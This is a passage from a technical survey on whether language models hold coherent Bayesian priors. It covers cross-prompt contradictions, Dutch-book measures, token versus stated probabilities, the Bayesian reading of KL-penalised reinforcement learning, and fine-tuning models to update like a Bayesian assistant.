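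The studies also differ in what they count as the model's probability. The probability of the words "Jane Austen" after a sentence about reading is a forecast of text, while a percentage that the model writes after a page of reasoning is the result of a calculation. The probability of the letter "T" in a chat about diabetes is somewhere between the two. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may be a poor measure of the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

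The positive results on base models are therefore compatible with the negative ones on chat models. Base models shift their forecasts in roughly the right direction when evidence appears in the text, and larger ones do so more reliably. This partly supports the idea that pretraining produces approximately Bayesian updating. But the updates are often far too large or too small, which is evidence against the claim that they come from one coherent prior.

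### Calculating a posterior without having a prior

The best results in this literature provide the least evidence about pretraining, because the ProteinWorld prompt contains every input to the calculation, including the prior. In the Xylocorein example, Gemma lists the four proteins and their equal prior probabilities in its written reasoning, calculates the probability density of the measurement under each, multiplies each density by its prior, and divides by the total. A spreadsheet could do the same calculation without having its own prior over proteins, so following these steps is little evidence that pretraining gave Gemma one.

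If the prompt had given Xylocorein a prior of 1% and Nebulase 99%, the same procedure would have returned about 23% for Xylocorein. The procedure works equally well for every prior, so we can't infer from a model's success with it which prior, if any, the model acquired in training. Pretraining contributed to the skill, since the model presumably learned about Bayes' rule and arithmetic from text. But Filbry and colleagues invented the proteins so that the model couldn't have learned from that text which one was more likely.

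20 Questions relies more on what the model learned in pretraining, because the likelihoods come from its knowledge of animals. The prior still doesn't come from pretraining, because Filbry and colleagues' method gives every animal on the list the same prior probability. People who play the game probably choose a dog more often than an aardvark, and a model may well have learned this from text, but the experiment doesn't use that knowledge.

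The log-loss argument concerns implicit inference, in which the network's next-token forecasts shift as the prompt grows, without any written calculation. Success at written calculation is not evidence for implicit inference, and failure at one does not imply failure at the other. For the same protein and the same evidence, Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 without written calculation and 0.967 with it, and only the first figure reflects implicit inference. Good implicit updating can also come from fine-tuning instead of pretraining. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on an exact Bayesian's flight recommendations raised a model's agreement with that Bayesian from near chance to 84%.

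A model can also choose its own prior for a written calculation, as GPT-4o and Claude did when they estimated who was the doctor. If the model started from the same number each time it was asked the same question, that would be evidence of a prior from training. But Filbry and colleagues found that probabilities from separate chats often contradicted one another.

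## Do answers to separate prompts fit one probability distribution?

A model can contradict itself across separate chats even if it predicts text perfectly. Suppose that in a set of conversations, people ask "Is the bakery open?" mostly when they can see lights on, and 70% of the replies are "yes". They ask "Is the bakery closed?" mostly when the windows are dark, and 60% of the replies are "yes". A perfect text predictor would give "yes" a probability of 0.7 after the first question and 0.6 after the second. Both forecasts are correct because they describe different conversations, but they conflict if read as credences about the same bakery, because the probabilities that it is open and that it is closed must add up to 100%.

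A claim, its negation and its paraphrases are different strings, so a low log loss doesn't guarantee coherent credences. Contradictory answers to separate prompts are evidence against the idea that a model has one set of credences and its answers reflect them however a question is worded. For the same reason, they are not in themselves evidence against the broader idea that the model has a task prior.

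### Turning contradictions into bets

In the Oslo example of a Dutch book, someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather paid 1.1 for a sure return of 1. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.5, a trader would instead buy the two tickets from that person for 0.9 and get the same return.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee per unit of total stake. In the Oslo example, the trader sells half a ticket on each outcome, collects 0.55 and pays out 0.5, for a profit of 0.05. The smallest correction that would make the credences coherent is the same size, since it changes them to 0.55 and 0.45, moving each by 0.05. The two quantities are equal for any finite set of events. A profit of 0.05 therefore always means that the stated probabilities can be made coherent by changing each by at most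 five percentage points.

The measure does not assess accuracy, so a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% still counts as perfectly coherent.

### Human-like errors in early models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. For each pair, the models gave separate probabilities for A, B, "A and B", "A but not B", "B but not A" and "A or B". Zhu and Griffiths combined these into identities that equal zero for any coherent forecaster, for example

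P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

None of the models gave coherent probabilities, and their errors followed a pattern known from experiments on people. Identities that add as many probabilities as they subtract came out close to zero on average. Identities that add one more probability than they subtract, like the one above, came out too high, and those that add two more came out higher still. The larger models made smaller errors.

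Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. In this theory, a person imagines N cases, counts those in which the event happens, and combines the count with a prior worth β imaginary cases for the event and β against it. If the person's underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1, so the prior pulls answers towards 50%. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.5 for "A or B". The average answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) equals 0.10 instead of zero.

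Zhu and Griffiths connect this theory to language models using de Finetti's theorem, treating the probability of the event as the hidden parameter. The theorem requires exchangeability, which the words of a question don't have. They concede this but suggest that exchangeability may still be a useful approximation at the level of meaning. They also acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people apply probability theory correctly to noisy samples, fits the models' answers equally well.

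Even if the explanation is right, it does not give the model a single coherent prior. A forecaster with one prior over all the events would satisfy the identity, because averages over one joint distribution always add up. The Bayesian Sampler violates it because it applies a separate prior to each question. It also predicts that the answers for an event and its negation add up to 1 on average, since the prior raises the smaller answer by as much as it lowers the larger one, and later experiments can test this.

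### Consistency checks on forecasts

People increasingly use language models to forecast events, and contradictions between forecasts reveal errors before anyone knows the outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from prediction markets and news articles and had a language model write logically related versions of them. They put each version to a forecaster separately and applied ten consistency checks to the answers. They counted a check as failed if the contradiction was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% probability and its negation 60%.

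OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions, and the paraphrase check on 56% and 53%. It did better on the check where one event implies another, failing 27% and 18%, but that check is easier to pass because it only requires one probability to be no larger than the other.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B). Across forecasters, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check was a poor guide to accuracy. This isn't surprising, since a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues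 tested only a small number of forecasters, and stronger models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues tried to correct incoherent forecasts from GPT-4o-mini. Before answering a question, their program also asked the model a related one, such as its negation, and adjusted the answers to remove the contradiction. The forecasts became more consistent on the check the program used, but not reliably on other checks, and they did not become reliably more accurate. Correcting the incoherence might have improved accuracy if it had been only a superficial fault in how the model reports its credences. The method can also fail to remove the contradiction it targets. If a question gets 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7, averaging neighbouring answers gives 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for its paraphrase, which are as far apart as before.

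### Separate conversations and shared ones

Filbry and colleagues compared answers from separate conversations with answers from a single one. They wrote 30 scenarios based on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting test. Ten paired an event with its negation, ten paired two wordings of the same event, and ten used a series of six thresholds, where a stricter threshold can't be more probable than a looser one. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in separate conversations:

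| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will fighting between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

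The Donbass answers allow a slightly different Dutch book from the Oslo one. A trader sells Gemini a ticket on the 75% threshold for 0.8 and buys one on the 70% threshold for 0.6. Whenever the first ticket pays out, the second pays the same amount, so the trader keeps at least 0.2.

In separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced a contradiction in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the rate fell to about 10% for Gemini and to 1 of 30 scenarios for Gemma-4-31B. It also fell markedly for Qwen-2.5-32B, an older model that doesn't reason before answering.

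These rates overstate how unstable the models' credences are. Filbry and colleagues counted any contradiction, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness. A model that answered 60% half the time and 65% the other half, whatever the wording, would fail the paraphrase test half the time. Some of the paired wordings also differ in meaning, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But neither problem is likely to explain answers of 35% and 88% for an event and its negation.

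Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent representation shared by their answers in different conversations. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish by counting contradictions, because a model with a stable view could contradict itself by reporting that view imprecisely. To establish the second claim, we need to know how large the contradictions are and whether they recur.

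Andrews and Sarkar provide both kinds of evidence in a study of share-price forecasts. They gave 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, a share's last 60 daily returns and asked about its return the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate session. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the two together 0.8167. A trader betting against these probabilities would be guaranteed a profit of 0.011, a third of the mismatch, because the trader has to spread the stake over three bets.

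The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so GPT-OSS-120B's answers were typically within 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set, while Mistral's were about 20 points away. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones were usually more accurate.

When GPT-OSS-120B was asked the same questions over five runs, 95% of its answers were identical to four decimal places, so randomness was not the main source of its contradictions. This repetition suggests that the model was calculating its answers from the 60 returns included in every prompt. If so, its near-coherence might come from doing the same calculation in each session rather than from a stable view about the share. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day two years later, for which recent returns are a poorer guide, the average profit rose from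 0.002 to 0.008.

Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could also increase the contradictions, in some cases about tenfold. One of the most harmful was a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The same remark accompanied every question, including questions about an event and its negation, so the prompts in effect contained different evidence. A forecaster who gave the user's opinion some weight could reasonably raise both probabilities, which makes this result weaker evidence of incoherence. A cleaner test was a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning, which also made the answers significantly less coherent.

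When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions nearly disappeared, apart from rounding error. This agrees with what Filbry and colleagues found within a single conversation. In both cases, the model could see the related questions or its earlier answers and make its new answers consistent.

### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

All of these studies used probabilities that the models wrote out. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) also used the probabilities that a model assigned to possible first tokens of its answer. The test set had 160 short texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For example, a hypothesis could follow from a premise, contradict it or do neither. For each text and label, separate prompts asked whether the label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

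The models were Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, and Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text.

| Source of the probability | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | "Yes" to both questions | "No" to both questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

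Qwen's token probabilities were much less coherent than the probabilities it stated, even though a stated number is only one of many that the model might have written. When the label was "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows from the premise, the average probability of "yes" was 0.11 for the claim that the label applied and 0.42 for the claim that it did not. These add up to 0.53, when they should add up to 1. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", so the word "not" wasn't the whole problem. Qwen's stated probabilities added up to slightly more than 1 on average. They were also very coarse, with 70% of them either 0.05 or 0.95.

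These results count against the Bayesian Sampler as a general account of language models. It predicts that the answers for a claim and its negation add up to 1 on average, but Qwen's first-token probabilities added up to about 0.74. It also predicts that the separate answers for three exclusive labels add up to more than 1. Jev's answers did, totaling 1.14 on average, but Qwen's first-token probabilities totaled 0.71.

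Jev's contradictions were about five times larger than its variation between identical requests would produce. Unlike the models in the other studies, it did no better when Li and colleagues put all ten questions about a text into one request. Jev may not use its answer to one question when answering the next, but its design is not public. Li and colleagues caution that larger models may be more coherent than Qwen, and cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 1.

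### Must a next-word predictor contradict itself?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that even a model with ideal token probabilities would state probabilities that contradict one another. On this argument, the contradictions follow from how language models produce answers, so better models will not eliminate them.

The argument assumes that an ideal model is "semantically coherent", meaning that the probabilities it assigns to answers depend on the propositions involved, so "yes" to a question is exactly as probable as "no" to its negation. The argument also assumes that the model outputs either the most probable answer or a random draw, and that it is uncertain which probability to state.

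Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that the model divides its token probability among three views of how likely they are:

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent, but the most probable answers come from different views, because views 2 and 3 agree about "A or B" and together outweigh view 1. A model that gave these answers would pay 30 for a bet that returns 100 if A is true, pay 40 for the same bet on B, and sell the same bet on "A or B" for 30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses 40. Drawing each answer independently at random doesn't fix this, because the answers for A and B would sum to the answer for "A or B" only about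 17% of the time.

Goldstein points out that a person unsure which view was right would average them. The averages in the last row are coherent because a weighted average of probability distributions is also a probability distribution. The contradiction arises because the model picks one answer for each question instead of averaging.

Goldstein's assumption that the model is uncertain which number to state is open to doubt. A model could work out the average first and then put nearly all of its token probability on "21%". Goldstein grants that this is conceivable but thinks that training discourages it, because text contains many different claims about likelihood and regularisation penalises extreme predictions. However, log loss rewards near-certainty wherever the next token is predictable, for instance after a multiplication sum. GPT-OSS-120B repeated 95% of its answers exactly, so it seems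 to have been nearly certain which number to state. If it had also been semantically coherent, those numbers would have been consistent with each other. Its remaining contradictions must therefore come from the slightly incompatible numbers it gave for related questions, rather than from uncertainty about which number to state.

Goldstein accepts that the argument also doesn't apply within a single conversation. If a model that can apply the rules of probability has already given 30% for A and 40% for B, it has only one sensible answer for "A or B". The low rates of contradiction that Filbry and colleagues found within conversations support this. But a model could sample 30% for A in one conversation and 10% in the next, and reason coherently from each. The answers in each conversation would then fit a distribution, but the distributions would differ. This raises the question of whether such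 credences belong to the model or to the conversation.

Hofweber and colleagues propose deriving credences from token probabilities, which avoids the argument in another way because the model never has to pick an answer. A semantically coherent model could give "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". Its most probable answers would be "no", "no" and "yes", which contradict one another, but the probabilities would be coherent. Goldstein replies that such probabilities are not beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce actions as human beliefs do. That may be right about belief, but it leaves open whether the probabilities fit a single distribution.

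Qwen's answers to separate prompts do not fit one probability distribution. Its first-token probabilities were more than twice as far from coherence as its stated probabilities. In Goldstein's account, an ideal model has coherent token probabilities but incoherent stated ones. Qwen is not semantically coherent, so Goldstein's argument does not explain its contradictions.

Goldstein expects training to push token probabilities towards semantic coherence, because people who accept A usually also accept "A or B", and a model that predicts their replies accurately should reflect this. His conclusion would follow if people asked related questions in the same circumstances. When the circumstances affect which question people ask, as in the bakery example, the most accurate predictor of the replies is not semantically coherent.

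## What does training after pretraining do to the prior?

A base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Developers therefore train it further before releasing it. This post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the replies in example conversations, using the same log loss as pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes replies, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer.

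The log-loss argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which favours replies that score well whether or not the model's probabilities match any frequencies. Reinforcement learning might make a base model's prior less coherent, and coherence in a released model might come from post-training rather than pretraining. This uncertainty affects much of the evidence so far, because the models that gave contradictory answers about diabetes, wars and share prices had all been through post-training.

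### The base model as a prior

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of reply y before reinforcement learning, π(y) its probability afterwards, and r(y) its reward. If training maximised only the average reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

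J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

A larger β makes moving away more expensive. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a Bayesian posterior.

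Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The first answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the second's by 1. After renormalisation, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

| Probabilities | Average reward | Penalty | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 88% and 12% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

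The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In the example, the reward acts like evidence that favours the first answer by 7.4 to 1. Halving β is equivalent to counting that evidence twice, and raises the first answer's probability to 98%. Fan extends this reading to supervised fine-tuning. If developers sample replies from the original model and weight each one by exp(r/β), fine-tuning on them trains the model toward the same π*.

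### Where the Bayesian reading stops

The prior in this formula is a distribution over replies, not over tasks, and updating it exactly can destroy the model's prior over tasks. Suppose a base model correctly predicts two tosses of a fair coin, giving HH, HT, TH and TT 25% each. If raters think mixed results look more random, HT and TH might get a reward of 1 and the others 0. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives HT and TH 44% each. No coin gives HT more than 25%, so this policy doesn't correspond to any prior over coins.

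Credences can become incoherent in the same way. A model might say "yes" with probability 0.6 when asked whether the bakery is open and 0.4 when asked whether it is closed. If raters prefer agreeable replies, and "yes" gets 0.5 more reward than "no" on both questions, the best policy at β = 0.5 says "yes" with probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.64, which add up to more than 1.

In practice, training may also not reach π*. Fan notes that common algorithms optimise approximations to J, and Korbak and colleagues point out that there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had moved a certain distance from the original. In that case, the formula describes the target of training with the penalty, but we can't use it to calculate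 a released model's probabilities from its base model's.

### Confidence before and after

Most comparisons of models before and after post-training measure calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 tests of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

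A Mistral base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were both fairly well calibrated, but a version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was significantly miscalibrated. DPO aims at the same π* as RLHF but learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this difference in calibration from the loss functions. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence reduces log loss, so pretraining should lead to this easy improvement. The DPO loss provides no such incentive. Miscalibration can also arise without post-training, since base models were underconfident on mathematics questions when they wrote out their reasoning first.

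The formula for π* shows that even a good reward can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and each is right that often across questions the model can't tell apart. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, their average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. At β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds by exp(0.4/0.5), about 2.2, and gives the first answer 84%, though it is right only 70% of the time. The new probabilities are coherent, since 84% and 16% add up to 100%, so a loss of calibration does not by itself show a loss of coherence.

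Two findings bear more directly on coherence. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when the chat format presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. A general preference for the model's own answers looks more like an effect of the format than a response to evidence, although who wrote an answer can be relevant evidence.

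### Learning from examples in the prompt

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested an ability that depends on a task prior. They gave models examples from an unfamiliar source, such as one person's survey answers, and measured how well the models predicted the next answer. A model has to start with many possible sources and use the examples to narrow them down. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

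These are the results for predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey, averaged over prompts with up to 21 examples. The last column is for models that Sorensen and colleagues trained themselves.

| Model | Base: loss, accuracy | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50, 42.1% | 4.10, 40.4% | 1.36, 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74, 41.1% | 4.35, 40.6% | 1.48, 44.3% |
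| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57, 41.6% | 1.76, 39.4% | 1.42, 41.7% |

A loss of 1.50 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 22%, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2%. Much of the increase in Gemma's and Qwen's loss must come from overconfidence, because their accuracy hardly changed. Flattening the probabilities would correct the overconfidence but not the drops in accuracy elsewhere, since it leaves the top answer the same. Llama's loss increased much less, which suggests that the harm depends on how the developer post-trains the model.

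Spectrum tuning fine-tunes a base model on varied tasks. Sorensen and colleagues collected the tasks from over 40 sources and held out some of the sources for testing. Each training sequence describes a task and lists examples in random order, and only the outputs count towards the log loss. This resembles how researchers train prior-fitted networks. The tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons on new tasks. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to sample from mathematical distributions, and their sampling improved on kinds of distribution not in the training data.

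In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tracked how models lost flexibility during fine-tuning. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism, on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose that side by default. With more training, or a weaker KL penalty, they also became worse at following an instruction to answer from the opposite side. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Further training only on identifying that answer restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged, so the default and the ability to depart from it are partly separate.

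The decline also appeared on questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of the training. The formula for π* applies to each prompt separately, so training on some prompts need not change the answers to others. These answers changed because the network uses the same weights for every prompt.

### Teaching a model to update

Post-training can also add Bayesian behaviour. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model chose among three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. Each user had a fixed set of preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and there were 624 possible sets. The researchers compared the models with a "Bayesian Assistant", a program that started with equal probabilities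 for all 624 sets and applied Bayes' rule after each round.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models in two ways. In one, the models learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses. In the other, they learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. This table gives accuracy on new flights after the first and fifth rounds:

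| Model | Original | Trained on true answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant's score rose from 58% to 81%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The original models barely learned from the user's choices. Base models without instruction tuning did no better, so post-training had not simply destroyed an ability from pretraining.

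Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, some of which are wrong, works better than training on the right answers, probably because the guesses are more consistent and so easier to learn from with ten conversations per user. Suppose that, after a certain history, the three flights are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The oracle's labels then vary from case to case, while the Bayesian Assistant makes the same recommendation every time. With unlimited right answers, by the log-loss argument, a perfect learner would learn how often each flight is right after any history, and could then recommend at least as accurately as the Bayesian Assistant.

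The improvement carried over to other tasks. After training only on flight recommendations, the Bayesian version of Gemma recommended hotels with 66% accuracy, compared with 37% for the original. For products from a simulated web shop, its accuracy was 73%, compared with 54% for the original.

### Beliefs inside the fine-tuned models

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's choices without representing any beliefs about the user. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked inside Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly Gemma. On held-out conversations, the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with it 84% of the time and the version trained on true answers agreed 69% of the time, while the original model's rate was close to chance, which is one third. When the Bayesian version disagreed, it tended to favour the Assistant's second choice. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly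 change either fine-tuned version's rate of agreement, although individual forecasts may have changed.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate the Assistant's beliefs from a network's internal activity. The probes began to work in layers 15 to 25 of 42. For beliefs before the last piece of evidence, the KL divergence from the Assistant's beliefs fell to 0.25 in the Bayesian version and 0.40 in the version trained on true answers. The researchers could recover almost nothing from the original model with the probes.

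A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the beliefs directly. They averaged the activity from cases that strongly indicated a preference, such as one for low prices, and blended it into the network's activity across eight layers and 33 tokens. They then checked whether the network's recommendation changed when the Assistant's recommendation would change, and stayed the same when it wouldn't. A network that never changed its recommendation could score at most 50%. The Bayesian version scored 77%, and the version trained on true answers scored 52%. Adding random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

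When the researchers transplanted beliefs from the Bayesian version into the other version, the latter's score rose from 52% to 61%, so better beliefs explain only part of the gap. In another test, they put the beliefs recovered by the probes into the Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. Agreement rose by 2 points for the Bayesian version and by 9 for the other version, which suggests that the other version contained information about users that it did not fully use. However, the probes were trained on the Assistant's beliefs, so they may have computed part of the recovered beliefs instead of reading them from the model.

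These results are good evidence that fine-tuning gave the Bayesian version something like a posterior over preferences, which partly controls its recommendations. They concern a small, fixed set of hypotheses and don't show that the model has a coherent prior about anything else.

### Coherence through self-training

Models can also become more coherent without an outside teacher. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), an early example, trained 60 small networks from scratch on an artificial language about the order of 200 objects. Fifteen simulated authors wrote each corpus, and each was consistent but disagreed with the others. The networks filled in blanks, so the chain rule did not guarantee coherence. A network's credence in a sentence was the probability it gave to the relation in that sentence.

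After pretraining, the networks' credences in a sentence and its negation added up to about 1, but the networks often violated the multiplication rule. Some also broke more than 15% of the transitivity constraints, which roughly require a network confident that a comes before b and b before c to be confident that a comes before c. Betz and Richardson then had each network write texts starting from its strongest beliefs and train on those texts, mixed with some of the original corpus. Both kinds of violation became less common. When the researchers introduced a fact that contradicted the corpus, networks that continued self-training learned it without becoming less coherent overall, and their credences changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Networks that trained on the new fact alone became badly incoherent.

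Kim and colleagues' self-consistency loss, which reduced drift in lists of answers, is a more recent example of coherence that came from later training. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that when such methods make a model more accurate, much of the improvement still comes from pretraining. In their theory, self-training searches for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability, so the useful information was already in that model. But the theory assumes that the joint probability doesn't depend on the order of the answers. They justify this assumption for in-context learning by treating in-context learning as approximately Bayesian, so their argument can't be evidence that pretraining made the model Bayesian.

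### How much credit does pretraining deserve?

When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users in their flight experiments with people, the original models did well after one round but did not improve afterwards. The researchers attribute the good start to the models' priors about travellers, for example that most prefer cheaper flights. Pretraining had apparently given the models reasonable priors about people, but not the ability to update them for a particular person. Fine-tuning added that ability, which carried over to hotels and shopping, presumably because the models had already learned what prices and ratings mean.

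A released model's behavior is weak evidence about pretraining unless its base model behaves the same way. Later training may have taught it to update correctly, and the rewards used in that training can produce contradictions on their own. Imran and colleagues avoided this problem by testing base models. The larger Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models changed their forecasts in the direction that Bayes' rule requires about three quarters of the time, and we can attribute that to pretraining.

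## Can the prior be measured, and do different methods agree?

Tests of updating don't reveal which prior a model starts from, but researchers have five main ways to look for it.

| Method | What the researcher does | What the method takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking | Asks the model to state a probability or a whole distribution | The stated numbers are the ones the model uses |
| Token probabilities | Reads the probabilities of the possible answers | The probability of a wording reflects the probability of the claim |
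| Repeated sampling | Asks the same question many times and counts the answers | The model gives a random draw, not its best guess |
| Choices | Works back from decisions to the beliefs that would explain them | The model acts roughly as a rational agent would |
| Iterated in-context learning | Turns the model's guesses into new data and asks again | The model draws its guesses from a Bayesian posterior |

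Each method also has practical weaknesses. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out that multiplying token probabilities penalises longer statements, and that a number the model writes out can change from one request to the next.

### One model, two distributions

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared two of these methods on Llama-3.3-70B. The model chose among 300 US airports for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. When the researchers asked 300 times for a single destination, at a temperature of 1, it named Chicago O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway 3%. When they asked for a probability for every airport, the answers covered 34 airports, and the top five shared 46% of the probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two results was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

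Huang and colleagues interpret the single choices as the model's best pick and the stated distribution as its beliefs. This is plausible, since the most helpful answer to a request for one destination may well be the most popular one. But at temperature 1, the frequencies of the single choices estimate the model's distribution over strings for that prompt. Anyone who took that distribution as the prior would conclude that the model was nearly certain of O'Hare.

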